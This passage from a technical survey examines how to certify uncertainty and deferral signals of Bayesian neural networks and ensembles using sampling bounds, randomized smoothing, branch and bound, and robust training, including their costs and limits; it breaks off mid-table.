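For these models, that conclusion is too strong if the aim is only to rank inputs, because $\lVert Px \rVert$ is larger for inputs that point further away from the training data. But the dependence on $s$ is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If $\lVert Px \rVert^2 = 0.2$ and the system defers above a variance of 0.1, it proceeds when $s = 0.5$ and defers when $s = 1$, even though the training data and the input are the same. A verifier could correctly prove the result for either value of $s$.

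## Guarantees obtained by sampling

Weight boxes and layer-by-layer methods give bounds that hold with certainty, but they quickly loosen as networks grow. If a small, stated probability of error is acceptable, a verifier can instead sample networks from the posterior and check each one.

### Drawing and verifying networks

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate probabilistic robustness this way:

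1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior, which gives an ordinary network.
2. Use an ordinary verifier to check whether this network has the property on the whole input region.
3. Record a pass or a fail.
4. Stop when a concentration bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, guarantees the chosen error and confidence.

Let $p$ be the true share of networks that pass and $\hat p$ the share among $n$ independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality states that

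$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p - p| \geq \theta\bigr) \leq 2e^{-2n\theta^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx \frac{5.298}{0.0002} \approx 26{,}492.$$

If 98% of the sampled networks pass, the true share lies between 97% and 99%, with 99% confidence. Halving the margin of error to 0.5 percentage points would take four times as many samples, but raising the confidence to 99.9% would take only 43% more.

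The number of draws does not depend on the number of weights. The same 26,492 draws are enough for a network with millions of weights and for the small aircraft collision network, which would need millions of weight boxes of the earlier size. Sampling also does not require truncating the Gaussians.

Sampling guarantees require independent draws of the network's weights. Variational inference and dropout allow this, but successive HMC samples are correlated. If the verifier picks at random from a stored list of HMC samples, the guarantee applies to that list, not to the true posterior.

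### Stopping early

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half of the networks pass. Fewer draws are enough when nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Cardelli and colleagues use a tighter bound that depends on $p$. Since $p$ is unknown, they compute a confidence interval for it and use the least favourable value in the interval.

In the experiments, with an error of 0.075 and a confidence of 92.5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 292 draws. The tighter bound requires at most 171 if the interval lies below 0.1, and at most 181 if it lies above 0.9. The reduction is larger for smaller errors. For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, the tighter bound requires about 2,750 draws once the interval lies above 0.98, if half of the allowed error probability goes to the interval.

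But the published algorithm recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every draw, so the stated confidence is no longer guaranteed. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, warn that such stopping rules are unsound because the results so far affect when sampling stops. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare the practice to repeating an experiment until the result looks right.

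The cap of 292 draws limits the damage here, and always drawing all 292 would remove it. A two-step scheme that gets a rough interval from a first batch, then calculates the number of further draws once, is also sound. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously.

### Experiments on digits and traffic signs

Cardelli and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. They checked whether changes to one small patch of an image could move a sampled network's class probabilities by more than a chosen amount. The verifier was too slow for larger regions. As the allowed changes grew, the share of sampled networks that stayed within this limit fell gradually for HMC and variational inference, but dropped almost at once from 1 to 0 for dropout. The networks sampled with dropout therefore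 behaved nearly like a single network, which suggests that dropout understates uncertainty.

The larger experiments, on all ten digits and on a traffic sign network with 4.3 million weights, used gradient attacks instead of the verifier. Their estimates can therefore be too high, even though the sampling error is known.

The confidence also applies to each image separately, so at 92.5% the guarantee allows three or four of the 50 digit images to have errors above 0.075. Each image took about 120 seconds. At the same speed, 26,492 draws would take three to five hours.

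### From passes to a deferral signal

A small change to the procedure would bound the averaged prediction, which the share of passing networks does not determine. For each sampled network, the verifier can record a lower bound on the probability of class $c$ over the whole region instead of a pass or fail. The averaged probability at any input in the region is at least the posterior average of these lower bounds. Hoeffding's inequality applies when estimating that average from the sampled networks because every bound lies between 0 and 1.

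Suppose the recorded bounds average 0.85 over 1,000 draws. With 99% confidence, their true average is at least

$$0.85 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.80.$$

A system that defers when its confidence is below 0.75 would then proceed throughout the region if it used the exact posterior average. Upper bounds below 0.75 for every class can certify deferral in the same way.

The method takes each network's worst input separately, so its lower bound can be far too low. In the earlier example of ten networks with weak spots in different places, the bound is 0, although the averaged probability never falls below 0.891.

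### Handing over control of a car

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker et al., 2019) applied the sample-size formula to a deferral rule in a driving simulator. A BNN chose the steering angle from a camera image. Its decision confidence was the posterior probability that the steering angle lay within a small distance of the chosen angle. When confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator, and below 0.6 it braked and asked the operator to take over. High mutual information also slowed the car.

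In one test, the car approached an obstacle 40 metres away in unfamiliar conditions. The rule raised the estimated probability of a safe drive from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error of 0.05 on each estimate. In familiar conditions, the car drove safely and never requested help. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose near the obstacle, so the result is weak evidence about other hazards.

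A second test, on a roundabout, measured how often the car stayed within safe limits across different weather conditions. The probability was 0.91 for variational inference, 0.77 for HMC and 0.58 for dropout, which did badly in the rain.

The study sampled networks to estimate the decision confidence for one image, and simulated drives to estimate the safety of the whole system. Each estimate requires 738 samples for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. Neither estimate covers an input region, so an attacker who alters the camera image could still raise the decision confidence.

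### Smoothing an uncertainty signal

Randomized smoothing covers a region without analysing the network's layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied it to labels, and Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to confidence. Let $s(x)$ be a signal between 0 and 1, such as the probability of one class. The smoothed signal $\bar s(x)$ is its average when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every input value. If $x'$ lies within a Euclidean distance $R$ of $x$, then

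$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\bar s(x)) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Bigr) \leq \bar s(x') \leq \Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\bar s(x)) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian probability function $\Phi$.

The average can change only gradually because the noise around $x$ and the noise around $x'$ overlap. In the worst case, the signal is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, and the attacker moves the input straight towards the side with zeros. Suppose that $\bar s(x) = 0.90$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90) \approx 1.28$, the smoothed signal stays at or above

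$$\Phi(1.28 - 0.5) \approx 0.78.$$

A system that defers when the smoothed confidence is below 0.75 would therefore proceed throughout this region. With $\sigma = 0.25$ the guarantee would be only 0.61. More noise makes the smoothed confidence change more slowly, but the network must then give useful outputs on very noisy images.

This guarantee applies only to the smoothed signal. Suppose the original confidence is 0.95 everywhere except at one altered image, where it is 0.10. The smoothed confidence is 0.95 at that image too, because random noise almost never lands exactly on one point. A system that uses the original signal would defer there despite the certificate. To benefit from the guarantee, the deployed system must average over noisy copies of each input.

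The region is also small for images with many pixels. A distance of 0.25 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each one by about 0.009. If every pixel can change by 0.1, the distance is 2.8, and the lower bound in the example falls to nearly zero.

The average must be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, as in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, Hoeffding's inequality lowers a measured average of 0.90 to 0.894, which reduces the guarantee from 0.78 to 0.77. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation at over 1,500 GPU-hours for smoothing 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 copies each.

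Kumar and colleagues tighten the bound by using the whole distribution of scores. The simple bound assumes a worst case in which every score is zero or one, which is far too pessimistic if every noisy copy scores between 0.85 and 0.95. Their method bounds how often the score can fall below each of several levels, then combines the results. In this example, using the level 0.85 alone raises the guarantee from 0.77 to 0.83. On two image datasets, their method certified high confidence for noticeably more images than the simple bound did.

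*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing works for the average of any bounded function and treats the model as a black box. It can therefore also certify disagreement, which is hard to bound from below with the other methods. Disagreement can be measured by the variance of a class probability, multiplied by four so that it lies between 0 and 1, as the bound requires. If the smoothed variance is 0.20 at an input, it cannot fall below 0.158 within the same distance as before, given the same noise. For a BNN, one can estimate the smoothed variance by drawing two networks for each noisy copy of the input and averaging half the squared difference between their probabilities.

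### Smoothing the decision to defer

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, smoothed the decision itself. They studied four designs in which a single network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, so one pass gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A threshold on this measure classifies each noisy copy as familiar or unfamiliar, and the majority decides. The networks had to tell the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on from pictures of house numbers. These are the shares of images, in per cent, with each certified verdict after ordinary training:

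| Design | Noise | Familiar, certified familiar | Familiar, certified unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, certified unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 0.1 | 83.2 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| PostNet | 0.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 99.3 |
| DDNet | 0.1 | 63.7 | 35.1 | 27.9 |
| EvNet | 0.1 | 53.2 | 43.0 | 54.9 |
| PriorNet | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PostNet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DDNet | 0.5 | 53.0 | 41.6 | 77.6 |
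| EvNet | 0.5 | 13.1 | 82.8 | 94.3 |

With noise of 0.5, the smoothed PostNet would send every image to a person, whether familiar or unfamiliar, and the smoothed PriorNet would send none. The certificates are correct in both cases, but neither system separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, probably because heavy noise makes all images look alike to networks trained without it. Training on noisy images gave a better balance for three of the four designs. For example, PostNet trained this way correctly certified 63.3% of familiar images and 93.4% of unfamiliar ones at noise of 0.1.

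For ensembles, *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) smooths the label that five networks choose together. Each network is trained with a different amount of noise to make the ensemble more diverse. The system abstains unless it can show, with the chosen confidence, that one label wins on more than half of the noisy copies of the input. With noise of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, one version kept the correct label within a certified distance of 1.0 for 20% of images, compared with 11% for a single network and 16% for an earlier ensemble. However, this much noise lowered the same version's ordinary accuracy to 47%, compared with 76% with noise of 0.25.

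The CEAR certificate covers the label but not the uncertainty signal. A label that wins narrowly on every noisy copy gets the same certificate as one that all five networks choose with near certainty. The certificate also does not rule out an attacker forcing the system to abstain, because at the edge of the certified distance the guaranteed share of copies with the winning label falls to one half, the point at which the system abstains.

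### The worst-performing outcomes

An average can hide a minority of networks that are confidently wrong. Zhang and colleagues, whose risk-averse method appeared at a conference in December 2025, therefore use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. They draw inputs and networks at random. Each outcome is the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, so a positive outcome is an error.

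For a clothing classifier, each of these values has an error of at most 0.1 with the stated confidence:

| Change to the image | All outcomes | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 0.1 per pixel | −0.19 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Rotation of up to 15° | −0.12 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Contrast | −0.15 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

On average the correct class leads, but in the worst quarter a wrong class has nearly all the probability. A digit classifier stayed below −0.98 in every case. The measure does not show whether a bad outcome came from the network or the input, because both vary. Isolating disagreement in the posterior would require fixing the input and sampling only the networks.

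Estimating the average over a smaller share of outcomes takes more samples. For digits, an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence took 2,520 samples for the full average and 38,844 for the average of the worst quarter. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 samples would be enough for the full average. The paper's formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but the paper describes combining a group of inputs with a group of networks. If each network is reused for several inputs, the true confidence may be lower than stated.

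### The ideal average and the deployed sample

A guarantee about the exact posterior average applies to a quantity that a deployed system can only approximate. Suppose the exact top probability is at least 0.80 throughout a region, and the system defers when its estimate is below 0.75.

If the system drew 30 networks once and uses them for every input, an attacker can search for an input where these 30 happen to give a lower average. The guarantee does not exclude this, but the 30 networks form a finite ensemble, so a verifier can check them directly. The result then holds with certainty for the deployed system. It provides much less information about the posterior, since with 30 draws Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 0.25 at 95% confidence.

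If the system draws new networks for every input, an attacker cannot know them in advance. At any one input in the region, the probability that $n$ new networks average below 0.75 is at most $e^{-2n \times 0.05^2}$. This bound is 86% for 30 networks and 0.7% for 1,000. The true probability is often much smaller, because the networks may largely agree.

*When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) lets the number of draws depend on the input. It uses confidence sequences, so the system can check its bounds after any draw without weakening the guarantee. For a deferral threshold, the system stops sampling when the lower bound for some class reaches the threshold or the upper bounds for all classes fall below it. A system could send unresolved cases to a person.

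Their experiments tested a related rule that stops when one class is certain to lead. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, the rule used an average of 48.6 draws per image and agreed with a 1,000-draw reference on 99.8% of images. Sampling with a fixed number of draws required 136 per image to reach the same agreement. About 10% of the images were still unresolved after 200 draws.

The threshold rule applies to one input at a time, so it complements a certificate for a region. If the ideal top probability is below the threshold throughout the region, a rule with 95% confidence wrongly proceeds at most 5% of the time. An attacker who can resubmit the same image gets a new set of draws each time, so the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts could be as high as 64%.

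## Cost, scaling limits and training for verification

Sampling limits computation by checking one fixed network at a time. Methods that cover a whole posterior with certainty must treat the weights as unknowns as well as the inputs, which has so far limited them to small networks or very small input changes. Training can also greatly affect what a verifier can prove about a network, even when the architecture is the same and accuracy is similar.

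### Why the problem is hard

Verifying a ReLU network with fixed weights is already NP-hard. Each hidden neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Once a solver fixes which neurons are active, the remaining problem is linear in the input. In a BNN, the remaining problem is still nonlinear because unknown weights multiply unknown neuron outputs.

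A BNN verifier also has to compute a probability or an average, which is a harder kind of problem. An NP problem involves deciding whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem involves counting the solutions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025), the preprint of the work mentioned earlier, uses a known counting result to show that verification is #P-hard for a fixed network with random inputs.

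The same hardness applies to BNNs, even when the input region is a single point. In a BNN whose first layer has zero weights and random biases, each uniform between 0 and 1, the biases pass through the first ReLU unchanged and act as random inputs to the remaining layers. If those layers have fixed weights, computing the BNN's probabilistic robustness exactly is as hard as the counting problem. This result applies only to exact answers in the worst case, so useful bounds may still be easy to find for many networks.

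### What each method costs

For one weight box, propagating intervals and calculating the box's probability mass each take time proportional to the number of weights. The two steps run one after the other, so their times should be added, but Wicker and colleagues multiply them in their complexity formula. Linear bounds take longer to compute than intervals, by a factor that grows with the number of layers.

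Bounding $N$ boxes takes $N$ times the computation for one, plus the computation to correct for overlaps among $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. With five boxes there are only ten pairs, but the correction still takes time. In the collision avoidance study, computing bounds took 0.544 seconds for variational posteriors and 0.073 seconds for HMC samples, which are single points and cannot overlap.

The computation per box is a poor guide to the total needed for a useful bound, which depends on how many boxes the posterior requires. The collision network would need at least 5.8 million boxes of the stated size, which would form about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ pairs. Wider boxes reduce the number but loosen the output ranges.

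The layer-by-layer recursion in *BNN-DP* avoids this problem, since its running time is polynomial in the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. But its bounds can be loose, and tightening them by splitting the neurons' ranges takes exponential time. Splitting the range of each of 128 neurons once gives $2^{128}$ pieces, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. *BNN-DP* therefore splits only the few neurons that affect the result most. Splitting ten neurons once each gives a manageable 1,024 pieces.

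For the functional Lagrangian with linear penalties, the exact softmax calculation at the end takes the most computation. At the maximum, each class's score is at the bottom of its range, at the top, or somewhere between, so the verifier has to check $3^K$ combinations for $K$ classes. *Make Sure You're Unsure* estimates that checking the 59,049 combinations for 10 classes would take milliseconds on a cluster of processors. The number rises to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ for the full set of 43 German traffic signs and about $5 \times 10^{47}$ for 100 classes, far more than any computer could check. A verifier for that many classes would have to replace the exact calculation with a looser bound, such as the interval calculation in BNN-DP.

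### Reported run times

The following times come from Wicker and colleagues for weight boxes, *Make Sure You're Unsure* for the functional Lagrangian, and *BNN-DP* for its own method. A dash means the paper's main text does not name the hardware.

| Method | Network | Inputs | Input change | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight boxes | Collision avoidance, 125 hidden neurons | 4 | Widths of 0.016 to 0.05 | 4 GPUs and 96 processor cores | 0.544 s per region, 61 hours for 1.8 million regions |
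| Weight boxes | Concrete strength, 100 hidden neurons | 8 | Varied | Same machine | 1.7 s per bound |
| Weight boxes | Digits, 128 hidden neurons | 784 | Up to 0.25 | 1 processor core | 24.8 s per image |
| Weight boxes | Two traffic signs, 471,000 parameters | 2,352 | 2/255 | Same machine as collision avoidance | 34.2 s per image |
| Functional Lagrangian | Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 784 | 0.025 | – | 538 s per image |
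| Functional Lagrangian | Photographs, largest dropout network | 3,072 | 0.001 | – | About 420 s per image |
| BNN-DP | Robot arm, 1 to 3 hidden layers | 8 | 0.0005 to 0.01 | 8-core processor | 13.2 s per test point |
| BNN-DP | Clothing, 1 or 2 convolutional layers | 784 | About 0.0006 | 8-core processor | 3.7 s per image |
| BNN-DP | Photographs, 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 3,072 | About 0.0001 | 8-core processor | 1.8 s per image |

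The last two changes are the largest that BNN-DP could certify, averaged over the test images. The rows cannot be used to rank the methods by speed, because the machines, networks and properties all differ. A valid and useful bound might also take much longer than the weight box times listed, because the stated boxes are too few and too small to cover a Gaussian posterior of this size.

*BNN-DP* compares its method with the functional Lagrangian on one machine. For the clothing networks in the table, the functional Lagrangian with truncation at five standard deviations took 545.5 seconds, and BNN-DP took 3.7. For numerical outputs, which need no softmax, the functional Lagrangian was as fast as BNN-DP on the sine data and faster on the robot arm, at 7.5 seconds against 13.2. The softmax step therefore probably accounts for most of the functional Lagrangian's time on classifiers.

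The digit results in *Make Sure You're Unsure* fit this explanation. Computing the ranges took about 17 seconds per image, and the search for penalties added between 514 and 523 seconds, whether the network had one layer of 128 neurons or two layers of 1,024. Since the time hardly changed with the size of the network, it must depend mostly on something else, such as the number of classes or search steps.

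On the photograph networks, by contrast, the preliminary bound propagation took longer than the functional Lagrangian. Computing the ranges took 51 seconds for the smallest network and 372 for the largest, while the functional Lagrangian added only 35 to 49 seconds. Bound propagation can therefore take up most of the running time for large networks.

The collision study could cover the whole input space because the network has only four inputs. The calculations took 61 hours in parallel and would have taken about 11 days one after another. The developer runs them only once, and the system can then look up the result in a table for any situation it meets. Such a table can't be built for images, because even halving the range of each of 784 pixels gives far too many regions, so a verifier has to work on one image at a time. At 25 seconds or nine minutes per digit, certifying every arriving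 image would take longer than asking a person to read it, so verification is more useful for auditing a sample of images before deployment.

### How far ordinary verifiers have come

Developers of verifiers for networks with fixed weights compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organizers ran every tool on standard cloud hardware. The previous round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

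The competition's 2025 problems included control networks with as few as two inputs. They also included residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, with 3,072 inputs for colour photographs. Some problems used much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million weights that the competition first used in 2022.

The BNN verifiers in the table have handled networks with at most 3,072 inputs, the same number as the residual networks, and far fewer weights than VGG-16. The largest Gaussian BNN in the table has 471,000 parameters. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, the networks that took photographs as input were random in only one layer.

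A finite ensemble is easier to verify than a Bayesian neural network because its members can be combined into one network with fixed weights. Any advance in verifying ordinary neural networks therefore applies to it directly. However, the combined network is several times larger than one member, and in the worst case verification time grows exponentially with network size.

### Branch and bound for probabilities

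Branch-and-bound methods have greatly sped up ordinary verification. In 2025, two groups applied them to the probability that a network with fixed weights and random inputs has some property.

Boetius and colleagues' algorithm splits the input space into pieces and tries to show that each piece produces either only acceptable outputs or only unacceptable ones. It adds up the probabilities of the pieces it has decided and splits the undecided ones further. On a set of aircraft collision avoidance problems, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method.

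Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the neurons instead. Each split divides the problem into one case where a chosen neuron is active and another where it is not. Within each case that neuron is linear, so the bounds tighten. The test was whether a network keeps the correct label with at least 95% probability when Gaussian noise is added to the input. These are the shares of problems, in per cent, that each approach decided within two minutes, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

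| Networks | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 92.5 | 48.4 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| Digits, 2 convolutional layers with 64 channels | 784 | 0 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, various designs | 3,072 | 7.0 | 57.0 |

Splitting inputs works well when there are few inputs, and splitting neurons works better for images. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their algorithm is sound and complete, but in their experiments they estimated the probabilities of the pieces by sampling, so the reported results are statistical, nearly always with confidence above 99.99%.

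No one has yet shown that either method works for BNNs. Boetius and colleagues point out that networks usually have far more weights than inputs, so the random variables in a BNN have many more dimensions. Halving the interval of each weight once in the small collision network would give more than $10^{377}$ boxes.

Splitting on neurons looks more promising because a network has far fewer neurons than weights, but the output can still contain products of weights after every neuron's state is fixed. For example, at $x = 1$ the network $w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ outputs $w_1 w_2$ when its neuron is active, which is not linear in the weights. Wang and Tsiotras's completeness proof relies on the bounds becoming exact once every neuron's state is fixed, and here they would not. The argument carries over at a single input if only one layer has random weights, because fixing the neuron states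 then makes the output linear in those weights. Over an input region, the unknown inputs can also multiply the unknown weights, so the output may again be nonlinear.

### Fewer random weights

Another way to reduce the cost is to choose a posterior with fewer random variables. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, as a product of two thin matrices:

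$$W = AB^\top,$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows, $B$ has $n$ rows, and both have $r$ columns. Only the entries of $A$ and $B$ are random. This reduces the number of random variables from $mn$ to $r(m + n)$. For a layer that connects 784 pixels to 128 neurons, with $r = 5$, the number falls from 100,352 to 4,560.

Factoring $W$ as $AB^\top$ would let a centred weight box of ±4 standard deviations hold 75% of the probability instead of about 0.2%, because it reduces the number of independent Gaussian weights from 100,352 to 4,560. It also preserves the independence that layer-by-layer verifiers need. Multiplying an input by $W$ is the same as multiplying it by $B^\top$ and then by $A$, so a verifier can treat the layer as two layers with independent Gaussian weights and no activation function between them. The weights in $W$ itself are correlated, which the usual variational approximation does not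 allow.

This calculation only addresses coverage, however, and a box with more mass is useful only if its output range is narrow enough. The extra multiplication introduces more products of unknowns, which tends to widen that range. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether the bounds become tighter or looser overall.

Toure and Stephens evaluate prediction and uncertainty but not formal bounds. Their networks predicted about as well as ensembles of five with up to 33 times fewer parameters, and they detected unfamiliar inputs much better than standard variational BNNs. Ensembles were sometimes better at assigning probabilities to familiar data. A low-rank posterior can therefore preserve the uncertainty signal, unlike the very narrow posteriors that made some of the earlier digit networks easy to verify.

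### Training with the worst case

Verifiers have an easier task when training has already favored networks with tight bounds. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, do this by changing the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that scores how well each weight vector explains the data. In its simplest form, their robust likelihood for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

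$$\lambda\, p_y(x, w) + (1 - \lambda) \min_{x' \in X} p_y(x', w),$$

where $X$ contains all the allowed changes to the image. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.25$, so the worst case counts three times as much as the original image. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so training replaces it with a lower bound from interval propagation. This bound has a gradient, so it works with both variational inference and HMC.

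Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original image and at least 0.60 on the whole region. Another gives 0.90 and 0.85. The ordinary likelihood favors the first network, but the robust likelihoods are

$$0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.75 \times 0.60 \approx 0.69 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.85 \approx 0.86.$$

The likelihoods of separate images multiply, so small differences compound quickly. If 100 training images all look like this and the prior gives the two networks equal probability, the first network is about 220 times as probable as the second under the ordinary posterior, but the second is about seven billion times as probable as the first under the robust posterior.

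Wicker and colleagues tested the method on digits with a single layer of 512 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.1. With ordinary training, they could not certify the label of any image. Training on attacked images made the networks keep the right label on about 80% of test images under attack, but the certified share was still zero. Training with interval bounds gave a certified share of up to 75%. The best result came from SWAG, a posterior approximation that fits a Gaussian to the weight vectors that ordinary training passes through. The same approach certified up to 73% of clothing images at 0.1, and up to 50% of CIFAR-10 photographs at 1/255.

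The formulas for interval propagation help explain why training on attacked images was not enough. In the first layer, a neuron with 784 weights of size 0.05 turns pixel changes of ±0.1 into a range of ±3.9. Later layers combine such ranges as if every neuron could reach its worst value at the same input. Training on interval bounds penalises these wide ranges, but training on attacks does not. One way to narrow them is to shrink the weights, and in this example weights of size 0.01 would reduce the range to ±0.8.

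The certificates cover the average of a fixed set of networks sampled from the posterior, so they are exact only for a system that stores and uses those networks. The 75% figure also applies only to the label, so a system could still defer on many of the certified images.

Wicker and colleagues examined the networks' uncertainty but did not prove bounds on it. For networks trained on digits, robust training raised the entropy on clothing images and kept it low on digits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary training led to more confidence on unfamiliar images of house numbers than on the familiar photographs. Robust training corrected this for every method except SWAG, whose posterior had the best certified accuracy on the photographs.

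The loss of accuracy from robust training depends on the task. On digits, accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the BNNs reached only around 60%, and the robust networks had higher entropy on familiar photographs too, which would mean more deferrals. The largest reported loss is on the two traffic signs, where accuracy fell from 98% to 72%.

### Training for low confidence

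The robust likelihood uses only labelled, familiar images, so it does not directly train a network to be unsure about unfamiliar ones. *Provable Worst Case Guarantees for the Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) adds unfamiliar images to the training set. Interval propagation gives an upper bound on the network's confidence over a region around each of these images, and training lowers this bound. After training, the same calculation can certify low confidence around new images.

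Their networks have fixed weights. *Make Sure You're Unsure* notes that their verification method fails on networks trained without this goal. The functional Lagrangian obtained guarantees for such networks, but most of its guaranteed AUC values were below 50%. For now, strong guarantees of low confidence seem to depend on training networks for them.

The idea works well with ensembles because if every member has low confidence, their average must too. If five members have certified upper bounds of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.45 on their top probability in some region, the ensemble's top probability there is at most the mean of those bounds, 0.36. Checking each member separately is therefore enough to certify deferral, without proving that the members disagree.

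Bitterwolf and colleagues reported that their guarantees cost little accuracy, in contrast to training for certified labels. Two years later, however, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) described the method as hard to train and a significant limit on accuracy. Their alternative, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, adds a second network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar. With $K$ classes, the system's probability for class $c$ is

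$$q(x)\,p_c(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}.$$

If the second network scores the input as unfamiliar, all the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Since $p_c(x)$ cannot exceed 1, an upper bound $q^U$ on $q(x)$ over a region limits the system's confidence there to at most $q^U + (1 - q^U)/K$. With ten classes and $q^U = 0.2$, the limit is 0.28.

This design removes most of the scaling problem for certificates of deferral. The verifier has to analyse only the second network, which can be small and trained with interval bounds, while the classifier can be any size. The formula also preserves the order of the classes whenever $q(x)$ is above zero, so adding the second network to a given classifier does not change any labels.

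The formula lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.80 and $q(x)$ is 0.9, the combined probability is 0.73, and a system with a threshold of 0.75 would defer. An attacker could also cause unnecessary deferrals by altering familiar images so that the second network gives them a low $q(x)$. To rule that out, the verifier would need lower bounds on both $q(x)$ and the classifier's probability around familiar images, which brings back the computation needed to verify the large network.

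### Confidence far from the data

Some BNN designs limit the network's confidence without any search over a region. They address a weakness of ReLU networks that Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf described in 2019. Far enough from the origin in a given direction, a ReLU network is linear, so the differences between its scores usually keep growing and its confidence approaches 1.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that Gaussian uncertainty in the weights can keep a two-class network's confidence from approaching 1, however far the input is from the training data. Making only the last layer random is enough for this result. For a network with several random layers, the theorem uses a linear approximation of how the output depends on the weights.

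Suppose that, far from the data, the score at distance $\delta$ in some direction has mean $a\delta$ and standard deviation $b\delta$. In the two-class model used earlier for Gaussian processes, the averaged probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{a\delta}{\sqrt{1 + b^2\delta^2}}\right),$$

which approaches $\Phi(a/b)$ as $\delta$ grows. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ the limit is 0.69, and with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ it is 0.98. A network without weight uncertainty has $b = 0$, so its confidence approaches 1.

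A limit below 1 guarantees deferral only if it is also below the threshold for proceeding. If that threshold is a probability of 0.75, $a/b$ must be less than about 0.67. Very narrow posteriors are the easiest to cover with weight boxes, but they give almost no protection because their $b$ is very small.

Increasing the variance of every weight does not solve the problem. If the last-layer weights are independent with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means form a vector $\mu$, the confidence is at most $\Phi(\lVert \mu \rVert / \sigma)$ at every input. Raising $\sigma$ until this bound falls below the threshold would make the system defer on every input, including familiar ones. A useful posterior needs low variance in the directions that the training data cover and high variance in the others, which generally requires correlated weights.

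The theorem also concerns inputs at unlimited distances, but image pixels stay between 0 and 1. An unfamiliar or altered photograph may fall far short of the distance at which the limit takes effect. The result is more relevant to sensor readings and other measurements with no fixed range, where a faulty instrument can produce values far outside the training data.

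## What a verified bound says about deferral

A proof that an uncertainty signal stays below its threshold shows that the system will answer throughout a region, but not that its answers will be right. Safe deferral involves three separate claims:

| Claim | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
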